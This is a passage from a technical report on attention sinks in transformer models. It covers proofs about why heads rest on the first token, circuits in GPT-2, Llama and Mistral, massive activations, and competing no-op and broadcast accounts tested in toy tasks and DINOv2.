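2. Now add one ordinary token x. The head must again write zero, and the start token contributes at most η. The attention on x multiplied by the length of W_OV x is therefore at most 2η. Adding more tokens can only reduce the weight of x. A similar argument with three tokens shows that no ordinary token ever contributes more than 4η at an ordinary position.
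3. Suppose that the theorem is false. Then, however small η becomes, there are models that give at least ε of their attention to other tokens in a fixed share of sequences. Some token must then regularly get at least a fixed weight γ, so the vector that the head would write from it is no longer than 4η/γ.
4. This applies to a whole set of tokens with a positive probability. Because their content varies continuously, the set includes two tokens, z and z′, that differ in a single content number by at least a fixed amount.
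5. Put first z and then z′ between the start token and a trigger t. The correct outputs at the trigger are (z + t)/2 and (z′ + t)/2, which clearly differ. But the start token, z and z′ all contribute almost nothing, so the head can write little more than a multiple of one vector, W_OV t. Since there are at least two content numbers, one can choose the difference between z and z′ so that it doesn't lie along this vector. The head then can't produce both outputs, which contradicts its small error.

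The second step rules out the cancellation that was possible in the simplified model, because the head must be right in every sequence, including those with no other ordinary tokens to cancel x.

Positions after the trigger need another argument, because they could also attend to the trigger. But when the trigger is the second token, the head has to copy it, so its value vector can't be short. Later positions must therefore give the trigger almost no attention. Ran-Milo then moves the trigger to the end of the sequence, so that these positions come before it and the first part of the proof applies to them.

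### The ReLU counterexample and deeper networks

A head with ReLU attention can solve the same task without any sink. Let T_i be 1 if token i is the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let O_k be 1 if token k is ordinary. For every position i after the first, set the attention from i to k to

A_ik = ReLU(T_i (T_k + O_k)) / (i − 1)

At the trigger, T_i is 1, so each of the i − 1 tokens after the start token gets a weight of 1/(i − 1), which gives exactly the required average. At all other positions T_i is 0, so every weight is 0 and the head outputs zero. The start token never receives attention.

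The contrast shows that normalization makes the sink necessary. The proof also works for kinds of attention other than softmax, if the weights always add up to at least some positive constant and adding a token never raises the weights of the others.

The result is much weaker for networks with several layers, because a token's influence can shrink in each layer. If every layer leaves 10% of the attention on the second token, only 0.01% of its original contribution remains after four layers. The theorem therefore shows only that at least one layer must have a strong sink at one or more non-trigger positions, and it does not specify where. It also covers only stacks of single attention heads, without MLPs or the residual connections that carry a token's vector past each layer.

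Ran-Milo's experiments go further than the proofs. A one-layer model trained on 16-token sequences gave the start token nearly all its attention at every non-trigger position, with little variation across 1,000 test sequences. In a model with residual connections and two layers of two heads, every head developed a strong sink. In a model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave the start token almost no attention, although other heads had clear sinks. None of the models with ReLU attention developed a sink.

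### How far the theorem applies

The proof guarantees a sink only if the error is extremely small. With 16-token sequences, as in the experiments, an ε of 0.1, and a generous difference of 0.1 between z and z′, the steps above lead to a contradiction only if the error is below about two millionths. In the experiments, training stopped once the largest error in a batch fell below one hundredth. The theorem therefore does not strictly predict the sinks in these models, and training may have favored them for other reasons as well.

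The task also requires the head to write exactly zero. A language model does not need this, because later layers may ignore a small output or cancel a constant one. So a pretrained head can give a moderate share of its attention to other tokens while it seems to rest, as many do. A model can also divide a task among several heads and MLPs, so no single head needs to meet the theorem's conditions.

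The theorem also doesn't explain why heads rest on the first token when other tokens would do. In Ran-Milo's task, only the start token has no random content, so it is the only token a head can reliably rest on. In ordinary text, a period may work almost as well. A separate question is how the first position acquires the key that attracts so much attention.

Within these limits, the theorem supports an explanation that the training studies could only suggest. If a head must write a variable output on some occasions and nothing on others, and its attention must sum to one, the solution includes a resting token. Llama 2's head 25 seems to fit this description, since it matters on code but not on prose, but applying the theorem to it directly would require knowing what the head computes.

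### Heads that return from rest during training

Heads that come to rest during training don't always stay there, although mutual reinforcement seems to imply that they would. In the early version of their study, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used HONOR to follow heads through the pretraining of OLMo-2-7B, a later model than the one Guo and colleagues used. Some heads, including head 13 in layer 15, came to rest and later started working again.

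This contradicts the idea that the loop is irreversible, but the loop itself may still exist. Guo and colleagues assume that the model can already predict the next token well without the head. This is always true in the simplified model, because the MLP is perfect from the start. In a real model, other components keep learning, and a new feature in an earlier layer may give a resting head something useful to copy. The push toward rest also fades as exp(−2α), so it is weakest when the head is most fully at rest.

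Part of the change could also come from the HONOR measure, which compares a head's output with the average in its layer. A head may cross the threshold because other heads' outputs have shrunk. To rule this out, one would have to remove the same head at several stages of training and check whether the loss on the same texts starts to depend on it.

Most of this movement probably happens before fine-tuning. In the published version, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the distributions of head scores hardly differed between base models and versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. This similarity makes a large reorganization unlikely, though it does not prove that the same heads rest in both versions.

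The stuck heads in BLOOM, by contrast, did not change until Schallon reset their weights, perhaps because softmax saturation weakens the training signal. Some heads in OLMo-2 nevertheless started working again, for unknown reasons.

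## How GPT-2 makes the first position a resting place

GPT-2 puts more than half of its attention on the first position, although it was trained without a start token. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces this to three interacting parts of the 124-million-parameter version: a constant in every query, the first layer's MLP, and the key weights.

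### A score that ignores the querying token

The formulas so far left out the biases in GPT-2's queries and keys. These are constant vectors that each head adds, so that q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q and k_j = W_K x_j + b_K. Before division by √d, the score that position i gives to position j then has four terms:

s_ij = (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)·b_K + b_Q·(W_K x_j) + b_Q·b_K

The second and fourth terms are the same for every target j, so they cancel in the softmax. The first term compares the attending token with the target. The third, b_Q·(W_K x_j), depends only on the target. If it is large for some position, it raises that position's score for every later token, like the fixed score of 6 for the first token in the worked example at the start of this report.

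Ran-Milo and colleagues calculated this term for every head in layers 4 to 11 of 12, leaving out the layers where sinks are weaker. The values for the first position were much larger than those for all other positions, with a clear gap between the two groups.

The term also equals g·x_j, where g = W_Kᵀ b_Q is a fixed list of 768 numbers for each head, one per coordinate of the residual stream. The first position therefore gets a high score if its vector is large in the coordinates where g is large.

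### Massive activations from a positional embedding

GPT-2 adds a learned vector p_i, the positional embedding, to the token embedding at position i. To isolate the first MLP's effect on p_i, Ran-Milo and colleagues passed p_i through this MLP without a token embedding, added the result to p_i, and called the sum the effective positional encoding. At the first position, most coordinates of this encoding are close to zero, but coordinates 138, 378 and 447 are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The lists g also tend to have their largest entries at these three coordinates.

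This encoding is an approximation, because the real MLP receives the token and its position together. To test it, the researchers ran the MLP on real tokens with and without p_i and compared the difference in output with their encoding. At the first position, the cosine similarity was above 0.99. When they included the first layer's attention and normalization, the median similarity fell to 0.76.

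The three coordinates are examples of massive activations, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* as values that exceed 100 and are at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in the same layer's output. In Llama-2-7B, where the largest was 2,622 and the median 0.2, they appear in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In GPT-2 and Llama-2-13B, they appear only at the first token.

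Their values hardly vary between texts, and Llama-2-13B depends on them only as constants. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in the layer where they first appear, perplexity on WikiText rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average values left it at 4.88.

Layer normalization makes the keys and values computed from such a vector nearly the same for every text. Suppose that a vector with 4,096 coordinates has two values of 2,500 and 1,500, and all the others are about 0.2. Its root mean square is about 46, so normalization reduces the two large values to 55 and 33 and the others to about 0.004, which leaves almost no information about the word at that position.

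### Ten conditions

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the circuit on 300 texts, 100 each from film reviews, math problems and programming tasks, all cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention to position 1 from the second half of each text, over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 |
| First positional embedding replaced with the second | 0.017 |
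| Effective encodings of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 |
| Raw positional embeddings swapped in the same way | 0.557 |
| First token's own embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 |
| All positional embeddings removed | 0.099 |
| Key weights for the three large coordinates set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 |

A head that spread its attention evenly would give position 1 about 0.034 in this test. By that baseline, replacing the first positional embedding or swapping the effective encodings removes the sink completely, while the first token's identity makes almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the sink comes from the processed positional signal.

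The evidence for the query bias is weaker. Without it, position 1 still gets about seven times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, so much of the sink must come from the first term of the score, which depends on the querying token. Removing the key weights for the three coordinates leaves position 1 with even more attention. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components contribute but do not identify them. Skipping all MLPs also disrupts much more than the positional signal, so that result is weak evidence about the first MLP in particular.

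Swapping raw embeddings is a weaker control than it appears. Both swaps exchange directions in the first MLP's output, and the amount they exchange is the length of that output along the first position's direction. If the output contains little of the raw embedding, the control changes very little.

### Neurons that switch heads off

These experiments measure where heads attend but not what they write. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured both in a retrained copy of GPT-2 medium that receives a start token at the beginning of each text. In the median head, after W_O is applied, the vectors written from other tokens are on average 19.4 times as long as the vector written from the start token. A head that attends only to the start token therefore writes almost nothing.

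A query bias pushes every token toward the first position equally, but a head needs to rest at some positions and work at others. Gurnee and colleagues found MLP neurons that help to control this. A neuron with activation a adds a·w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is its vector of output weights. Ignoring normalization, this changes a later head's query by a·W_Q w_out, and its score for the first token, before division by √d, by

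a · (W_Q w_out)·k_1

The researchers scaled w_out to length 1 and calculated the second factor for every pair of neuron and head. A positive value means the neuron increases the head's attention to the first token and quiets the head, and a negative value means the opposite. In the report's first worked example, a matching content token scored 10 and the first token scored 6. A neuron that added 5 to the first token's score would raise that token's share of the attention from 0.018 to 0.73, so the head would mostly rest despite the match.

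This factor can only suggest candidates, because a neuron may also raise the scores of all other tokens, which would leave attention unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues therefore removed a neuron's contribution from the input of a single head, at the current position only. For neuron 3594 in layer 4 and head 0 in layer 5 (counting from zero), removing positive activations reduced attention to the start token and made the head's output vector longer. They show similar results for five more neurons. The experiment shows how the model can reduce this head's output, but they do not explain which texts activate neuron 3594.

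### The first position in Llama models

Llama models have no query biases and add no positional embeddings to the residual stream. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes Llama's attention sinks to the causal mask instead. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first attention layer returns its own value vector unmixed. At every later position, the layer averages several vectors, which partly cancel.

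Peng and colleagues derive the effect on length from a simple model in which all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine α with a common axis. If p_j are the attention weights, the expected squared length of a head's output is

α² + (1 − α²) Σ_j p_j²

At the first position, the only attention weight is 1, so the length is 1. With α = 0.5 and attention spread evenly over 16 tokens, the length is about 0.54. In Llama-3.1-8B without a start token, the length of the first layer's attention output also fell, from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at index 64.

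However, the vector's length cannot be the whole signal. In Llama-3.2-1B, the length was 1.04 at the first position and 1.03 at the second, yet only the first became a strong sink. Peng and colleagues also find that the vector's direction is more consistent at the first position. The MLPs in the first two layers then turn this vector into a long one that points the same way for almost every text.

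Repeated words provide a more direct test. Averaging identical value vectors gives the same vector, so after hundreds of repetitions a word should look like a first token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this in Llama 2. After long repetition, the first attention layer's output approached its output for the word alone, and the repeated tokens received long vectors and high attention. Setting a few MLP neurons to zero shortened the vectors at both the start token and the repetitions. The paper links this misidentification of repeated tokens as first tokens to a known failure in which models asked to repeat a word produce unrelated text.

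Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the amplification in more detail in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. MLPs in Llama multiply two functions of their input, so if one input coordinate has a large value x, both functions can grow in proportion to x and the output roughly with x². In one Llama-3.2-1B example, coordinate 894 of the second MLP's input was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. The massive activations in this model reach about 400. Mao and colleagues found one such coordinate in each of six models, but its location and sign differed.

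They then overwrote the coordinate at the first token in ten sentences and measured attention in the next layer. Setting it to −7.5 or below removed the massive activations and cut the first token's average share from 0.89 to about 0.46. The share stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upward, including zero. The model can therefore form the sink without a large positive value there, and only a strongly negative value prevents it. Part of the remaining 0.46 comes from the mask, as in any short text.

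A long vector at the first position attracts attention only if queries match its key. Gu and colleagues found that this key is shorter than the others but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which makes the score high. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), sinks form in heads whose queries align better with this nearly constant key than with ordinary keys. Such an alignment can have the same effect as GPT-2's query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that W_Q could produce this alignment from a feature that is the same at every position.

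### Mistral's start token

Removing the start token shows that even similar models can identify the first position differently. Peng and colleagues counted the heads that meet the first-token rule:

| Model | With start token | Without | Without, leaving out the first two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 90.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

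The Llama models recover their sinks within two layers, but Mistral's sink depends on the start token itself. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training that let later tokens attend only to a limited window of recent text. However, they did not train models that differ only in this limit.

Mistral's loss fell slightly without the start token, from 2.44 to 2.39. Its heads may have rested on other tokens instead, since Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Mistral-7B at delimiters and at words such as "of".

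### Signals outside the vocabulary directions

A very long vector at the first position could interfere with predictions if the unembedding matrix turned it into large logits. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) found that Llama 2 mostly avoids this. Singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix orders the directions of the residual stream by how strongly they affect the logits. Cancedda calls the weakest 5% "dark". In Llama-2-13B, the fourth layer's MLP writes a long vector at the start token that lies almost entirely in these directions. The vector remains until the last few layers, which erase it and write a prediction in its place. In the 7B model the vector comes from the second layer, and in the 70B model it forms in two steps, in the third and ninth layers.

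Cancedda tested what the dark directions do by removing parts of the residual stream on 405 English prompts. After the fourth layer of the 13B model, prediction error stayed high unless the dark directions were kept. To check whether they carry information about the text, Cancedda then swapped the filtered parts between texts instead of deleting them. This changed every position except the start token, whose vector is the same in every text. Keeping the dark directions no longer made a sharp difference, but it did when Cancedda filtered only the start token. Their main function in this model therefore seems to be maintaining the sink.

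Removing a quarter of the other directions after layer 12 (counting from zero) raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74, as long as the dark ones stayed. Some other tokens that attract a lot of attention also have strong dark signals, but these point in different directions from the start token's. Cancedda could not determine whether heads rest on these tokens.

### What a general fix would have to change

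Developers may want to remove sinks because massive activations make it harder to store a model's numbers at low precision, and because sinks obscure attention maps. Several parts of the GPT-2 circuit could be targeted, but none is common to all models. Ran-Milo and colleagues point to earlier studies that found sinks in models without query biases, without MLPs and without positional encodings. Removing sinks from a trained model therefore requires changing the mechanism that model uses. For example, deleting the query bias would do nothing in Llama, and removing the start token affects Mistral far more than Llama.

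Changing one component before training may not prevent the sink either, since training could build it from other parts. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from comparing models that differ in many ways, and Ran-Milo and colleagues did not retrain GPT-2 with each component removed in turn. But the evidence fits the explanation that a head's surplus attention has to go somewhere.

Reducing the massive activations themselves is a more general approach, but it may not be enough. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), an intervention at the layer where they arise weakened the sink but did not eliminate it. The paper concludes that massive activations cause sinks, rather than the softmax. Guo and colleagues' small models are evidence against this as a general rule, since those trained with plain gradient descent formed sinks without an unusually long vector.

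Sun and colleagues addressed the need more directly by training a small GPT-2 in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value. Massive activations disappeared, most attention went to the extra key, and the model performed as well as the standard version. Massive activations still appeared when the extra key and value were fixed at zero instead of learned.

Another fix keeps the sink and makes it easier to form. Peng and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model with some coordinates of the residual stream reserved for the first position. At one learning rate, its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 55.35%, compared with 53.38% for the ordinary model and 55.36% for a model whose heads could scale down their own output. By the same count, 75% of heads had a first-token sink in the model with reserved coordinates, compared with under 1% in the model whose heads could scale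 down their output, so the number of sinks alone is a poor measure of whether a fix has improved a model.

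## Does the resting token do nothing? Evidence from Gemma 7B and vision transformers

Researchers have proposed three accounts of what the sink at the first position is for. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that it keeps a deep model from mixing its tokens' representations too much. On the no-op account, the sink is just where a head puts its attention when it has nothing to write. On the broadcast account, the sink holds a vector of ordinary length, and heads use it to give many positions the same information.

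### Why mixing can go too far

An attention head writes a weighted average of vectors from different positions, and repeated averaging makes those vectors more alike. In a transformer without residual connections or nonlinear parts, the differences between the tokens' vectors and their average shrink exponentially with depth. Researchers call this rank collapse. A related problem occurs when a text ends with the same token twice. The final vectors of the two copies can become almost identical as the text before them grows. Barbero and colleagues attribute both problems to over-mixing.

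They measure mixing by how much the final vector at position j changes when the starting vector at position i changes slightly. For a model with L layers, they prove the upper limit

‖∂x_j^(L) / ∂x_i^(0)‖ ≤ C^L Σ_paths ā^(1) ā^(2) … ā^(L)

Each path leads from i to j in L steps, one per layer. The factor ā for a step is the sum of all heads' attention weights along it, plus a small term if the path stays at the same position. C limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Attention to the first token lowers the factors for steps between other tokens. The first token can't pass the change on either, because it attends only to itself. The proof treats attention patterns as fixed, so it leaves out any effect the changed token has on where heads attend.

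A made-up model with one head per layer shows why depth matters. It has ten content tokens, and each layer adds its head's weighted average to every token. The head gives a share s of its attention to a first token with a value of zero and splits the rest evenly among the content tokens. Ignoring the mask, MLPs and normalization, a change of size 1 in one content token changes every other content token by ((2 − s)^L − 1)/10 after L layers, and changes the token itself by that amount plus 1. The table shows the effect on another token as a share of the effect on the token itself.

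| Attention on the first token | After 10 layers | After 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 14% | 62% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 8% |

Without the sink, the change soon affects every token almost equally, so the tokens lose most of what distinguished them. A share of 0.90 limits the problem in a model with 10 layers but not in one with 30.

### Changing one word in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They replaced a single word in a text, for example "greatest" with "best", and measured how much the representations at each position and layer changed, with and without the start token. Without the start token, the representations changed much more, and the attention maps of four heads became much smoother, meaning the heads spread their attention over more tokens.

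This shows that the start token limits mixing in Gemma, but it doesn't show that models develop sinks for that purpose. A head that loses its resting token has to write something from the remaining tokens, so the no-op account predicts the same result. Gemma's weights had also adapted to the start token during training, and a model trained to work without a sink might limit mixing in some other way.

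### The apostrophe head

One head in Gemma's first layer shows how resting limits mixing. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the start token. In the example that Barbero and colleagues show, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. They compare the head to an if-else statement and call it a real-world example of the Bigram-Backcopy task.

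The comparison fits the two states, but the trained head in that task copies a token at each trigger, and ablation has shown how it affects predictions. For the apostrophe head, the evidence is an attention pattern and the lengths of the value vectors, which show when the head writes a long vector but not what later layers do with it.

### Model size, context length and a missing start token

If over-mixing is the reason for sinks, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger ones. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in three Llama 3.1 models that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average, a much stricter threshold than the usual 0.3:

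| Model | Layers | Heads above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 78.3% |

The order is as predicted, but the three models also differ in width and number of heads. A larger model may have more specialized heads, each useful at fewer positions. If so, the no-op account would predict the same order.

The researchers also trained small models on texts of different lengths, and longer training contexts led to stronger sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also identifies the range of context lengths in training as one of the main causes. Part of the reason may be that a head has to divide its attention among more tokens in a longer text. In this report's first worked example, a first token with a score of 6 gets 0.976 of the attention when ten other tokens score 0. With 1,000 such tokens, it would get only 0.29. To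 keep its share, its score would have to rise by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. So a head needs a stronger sink to write as little in a long text as it would in a short one.

The effect of removing the start token depends on how a model was trained. In the model always trained with a start token, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which means perplexity rose from about 15 to about 1,900. But sinks also formed at the first position in models that Barbero and colleagues trained without a fixed start token. A model trained with the same token always first seems to learn to identify its resting place by that token rather than by its position.

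Some pretrained models use both cues. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* swapped the start token with the token at position 16 in three models. The start token remained a sink in its new position, and the first position also remained a sink, with a strength that varied between models. A model with a second cue may cope better without the start token, and Mistral's loss fell slightly when Peng and colleagues removed it. A high loss after removal wouldn't favor one account, since the model could be missing a token for its heads to rest on, a limit on mixing between tokens, or a vector that its later layers depend on.

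### How short a resting token's value must be

The no-op account makes a more specific prediction, which is that a resting token's value vector stays within the limit given with this report's first worked example. Fesser and colleagues derive that limit as follows, with all vectors measured after W_O:

1. Let s be the sink, with a weight A_s of at least 1 − ε. The head's output is o = A_s v_s + r, where r is the contribution of all other tokens.
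2. The other tokens' weights add up to at most ε, and no value vector is longer than V. The length of r is therefore at most εV.
3. Since A_s v_s = o − r, and o is no longer than δ, the length of A_s v_s is at most δ + εV.
4. Dividing by the smallest possible weight gives ‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV)/(1 − ε).

For example, suppose the sink gets at least 95% of the attention (ε = 0.05), the output has length at most 0.1, and the longest value vector has length 5. The sink's value vector then has length at most 0.35/0.95, or about 0.37. Of the 0.35, 0.25 comes from the possibility that the other tokens cancel part of the sink's value.

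The bound is useful only for strong sinks. With the same δ and V, it exceeds 5 and rules out nothing once the sink's share falls below about 0.51. A head that barely meets the first-token rule, with a share of 0.3, could write almost nothing even though its sink has a long value vector.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* cites the short value vectors at sink tokens in BERT, vision transformers, Llama and OLMo as evidence for the no-op account. It also cites the success of gating, which lets a head scale down its own output. Sok and colleagues' experiments removing single heads also support this account, since in deeper layers the heads with higher first-token scores tended to matter less. But another head may have compensated for the one removed.

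### Why broadcast gives nearly rank-one output

In a broadcast, the same attention pattern leads to a different output. Suppose three positions give a sink 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 of their attention, and the sink's value vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. The sink contributes (2.85, 3.80), (2.91, 3.88) and (2.97, 3.96) to their outputs, all multiples of (3, 4). If no other value vector is longer than 5, the other tokens together add a vector of length at most 0.25 to each output.

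Fesser and colleagues write the outputs at all positions as the rows of a matrix O, so that

O ≈ a_s v_sᵀ

where a_s lists the attention that each position gives to the sink. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of one vector has rank one. To measure how close a real head comes to this, they use the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give 102/100, or 1.02.

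Identifying a broadcast requires both the length of the sink's value vector and the stable rank of the head's output, because a head that writes a tiny constant vector everywhere also has rank-one output. A very short value suggests a no-op, while a value of ordinary length with a stable rank near one suggests a broadcast.

If every position receives the same vector, the differences between positions do not change, so nearly rank-one output does not mean that the tokens themselves collapse.

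### Two toy tasks

Fesser and colleagues checked these signatures on two artificial tasks in which they knew what the sink had to do. Both tasks used sequences of 32 random vectors.

In a version of the no-op task designed for interventions, a layer with one head must leave some tokens unchanged and turn the others into zero. The head therefore has to add nothing to the residual stream for the unchanged tokens and cancel what is already there for the others. Every sequence starts with the same dedicated token. The head placed 99.3% of its attention on this first token when processing tokens that should stay unchanged, but only 1.2% when processing the others. The first token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens.

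In the broadcast task, a two-layer model must find the token that points furthest in a certain direction and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The selected token differs between sequences, so the sink's position has to change too. In the second layer, the sink received 96.7% of the attention on average.

The researchers then changed either the sink's value or the attention it received. For the broadcast model, they made this change in the second layer. The table gives the resulting mean squared error on each task.

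| Change | No-op task | Broadcast task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Sink's value set to zero | 0.019 | 3.07 |
| Sink's value taken from another sequence | 0.019 | 1.95 |
| Sink's value replaced with an ordinary token's | 0.500 | 2.01 |
| Attention to the sink removed and redistributed | 0.144 | 2.27 |

Setting the value to zero separates the two mechanisms most clearly. Removing attention to the sink harms both models, so that experiment alone can't distinguish a resting token from a broadcasting one. The third row is uninformative for the no-op task because the dedicated token has the same value in every sequence.

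For the broadcast task, the third row shows that the sink carries specific content. When the researchers scored the altered output against the answer that the other sequence's token would require, the error fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Swapping in an ordinary token's value from the other sequence gave an error of 2.12. In the first layer, swapping the selected token's value reduced the error only to 1.87, even though that layer also gave the token 93% of its attention and failed badly when its value was set to zero. Attention patterns and ablation would both have suggested that the first layer carries the message too. In another trained model that the paper describes, the first layer does the broadcasting, so the location seems to depend on the training run.

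Further training runs address a weakness of Ran-Milo's necessity theorem, which assumes that a head must write almost exactly zero. In these runs, sinks also formed when the no-op task required only a reduced output. They formed fastest when about half of the tokens needed no update, and more slowly when such tokens were rare or very common.

### Two groups of sinks in DINOv2

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They usually add a classification token, and every token can attend to every other. Fesser and colleagues examined several of these models, including DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabeled images. The main sink was the classification token in the early layers and patches in deeper layers. Some heads in the large version of DINOv2 had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while neighboring heads never had one.

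In the giant version, the sinks fell into two groups. One group, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than 0.2 times the usual length, as the no-op account predicts. The other, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and nearly rank-one output, as in a broadcast. CLIP, an OpenAI image model, also had both groups.

The researchers then repeated their interventions on pretrained models and measured how much the final representations of the patches changed. For sinks in the no-op group, setting the value to zero or replacing it with a sink value from another image made little difference. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value or removing attention changed the representations much more. For the broadcast group, setting the value to zero changed the representations substantially.

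But replacing a broadcasting sink's value with one from another image, or with the head's average sink value, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. So in the heads tested, the shared vector is largely the same for every image. It works more like a constant that later layers depend on than like information about the image. This is a much weaker form of broadcast than in the toy task, where the value carried the content of a particular token.

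Fesser and colleagues also trained a smaller model, in which about a quarter of the sinks were neither no-op nor broadcast. They classified a sink as no-op if its value was at most 0.2 times the usual length and as broadcast if it was at least 0.5 times. The counts also depend on the definition of a sink. When the researchers required all positions, rather than 90% of them, to give the sink at least half of their attention, the number of no-op sinks per image fell from 0.25 to 0.02.

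### What registers change

Registers are extra learned tokens that developers add to a vision transformer and discard at the end. They hold computation that would otherwise take over image patches. In a version of DINOv2 with four registers, Fesser and colleagues found that the registers absorbed most of the sink attention from the patches and the classification token. Both kinds of sink persisted on the registers: most had short value vectors, and a smaller group had value vectors of ordinary length and nearly rank-one output.

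The researchers who proposed registers had suggested that they collect information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing all register vectors, at the output of every layer, with their averages over 10,000 images. This removes everything that a register could have learned about a particular image. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark, hardly changed:

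| DINOv2 with registers | Original | Registers fixed at their averages |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Base | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Large | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Giant | 87.0% | 87.0% |

This agrees with the small effect of swapping sink values between images. However, a classification score may miss information that matters for individual patches. In the models that Fesser and colleagues trained, adding four registers left average ImageNet accuracy at about 69.3% but raised a segmentation score, which measures how well a model labels each part of an image, from 0.438 to 0.499. The registers may have helped by keeping patches free for local detail, without themselves carrying any information about the image.

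### Which accounts can be true together

The over-mixing account describes how resting benefits the whole network, and it is compatible with the no-op account of what a single head does, because a head that writes nothing doesn't mix information between tokens. Resting may be how deep models avoid over-mixing, even if each head learned to rest only because its output was unhelpful at most positions.

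A constant broadcast is also compatible with less mixing. If the sink's vector doesn't depend on the other tokens, attending to it keeps the differences between those tokens out of the head's output, whatever the vector's length. The need to avoid over-mixing therefore can't explain why sink values become short. Broadcasting information about the input does mix tokens, because it spreads the content of some to others.

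A single strong sink in a single head can't be both a no-op and a broadcast, since its value can't be both negligible and substantial. One model can still contain both kinds of sink, as DINOv2 does. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that one can suppress sinks without making language modeling worse, which suggests that language models don't need them to avoid over-mixing. Models with suppressed sinks must then either tolerate more mixing or limit it by other means.

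### From images to text

The results on images don't carry over directly to language models, because most of them have a causal mask. In a vision transformer, a patch or register can gather information from the whole image before other tokens attend to it. The causal mask prevents a start token from gathering anything from the text after it, so later tokens can get a constant from it but no information about that text.

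Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, tested what happens when the start token does carry such information. Without retraining the models, they let the start token attend to the entire prompt at one layer while the model read the prompt, and left the mask unchanged for all other tokens. In four models that process images and text, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over the same step-by-step prompting without the change. These gains are modest compared with the variation between test runs, and Zhu and colleagues note that an earlier study found only marginal gains from a similar change on video and audio.

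The change also weakened the sink and moved attention toward the words and images in the prompt, so the improvement may come from information that later tokens get from the first position, or from heads that attended elsewhere because the token they usually rest on had changed. The experiment shows what a model can do with an altered start token, which doesn't establish what the token normally contributes.

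The most direct test of the no-op account in a language model would set only the first token's value vectors to zero and leave all attention patterns unchanged. In the closest experiment, Sun and colleagues set Llama 2's massive activations to zero, but this changes the first token's keys as well as its values. The resulting collapse could mean that heads lost the token they rest on, a useful constant, or both. Swapping values between inputs was informative in vision transformers, but it would reveal nothing about a fixed start token, whose values are the same in every text.

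Sun and colleagues also split the attention output in Llama-2-7B into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", these sink tokens were the first word and the first period. Together they added nearly the same vector at every position, and the pattern was similar for other texts. This resembles the constant broadcast in DINOv2 more than a pure no-op, but measurements by Gurnee and colleagues suggest that most heads in GPT-2 medium come close to a pure no-op.

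### Sinks later in a text

Sinks at later positions can do more, because a period or a line break can attend to everything before it. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose that these sinks label the tokens that attend to them. For the first token, they defer to the no-op and constant-bias accounts.

Their example is a task in which a model must average the numbers after a separator, so that "4, 9, separator, 2, 6" gives 4. In the first layer of their solution, every token after the separator attends to it and receives a large value in one coordinate, which serves as a tag. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all tagged tokens and averages their numbers. Because only some tokens receive the separator's vector, a sink with a constant value can still give later layers information about the text.

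The proof shows that this mechanism can solve the task, but it doesn't show that every solution needs it. In Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft, Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. The head's outputs clustered by which sink each token attended to, and similar clusters were still visible in layer 17. We would expect these clusters if the sinks add tags, but they don't show that later layers use the tags.

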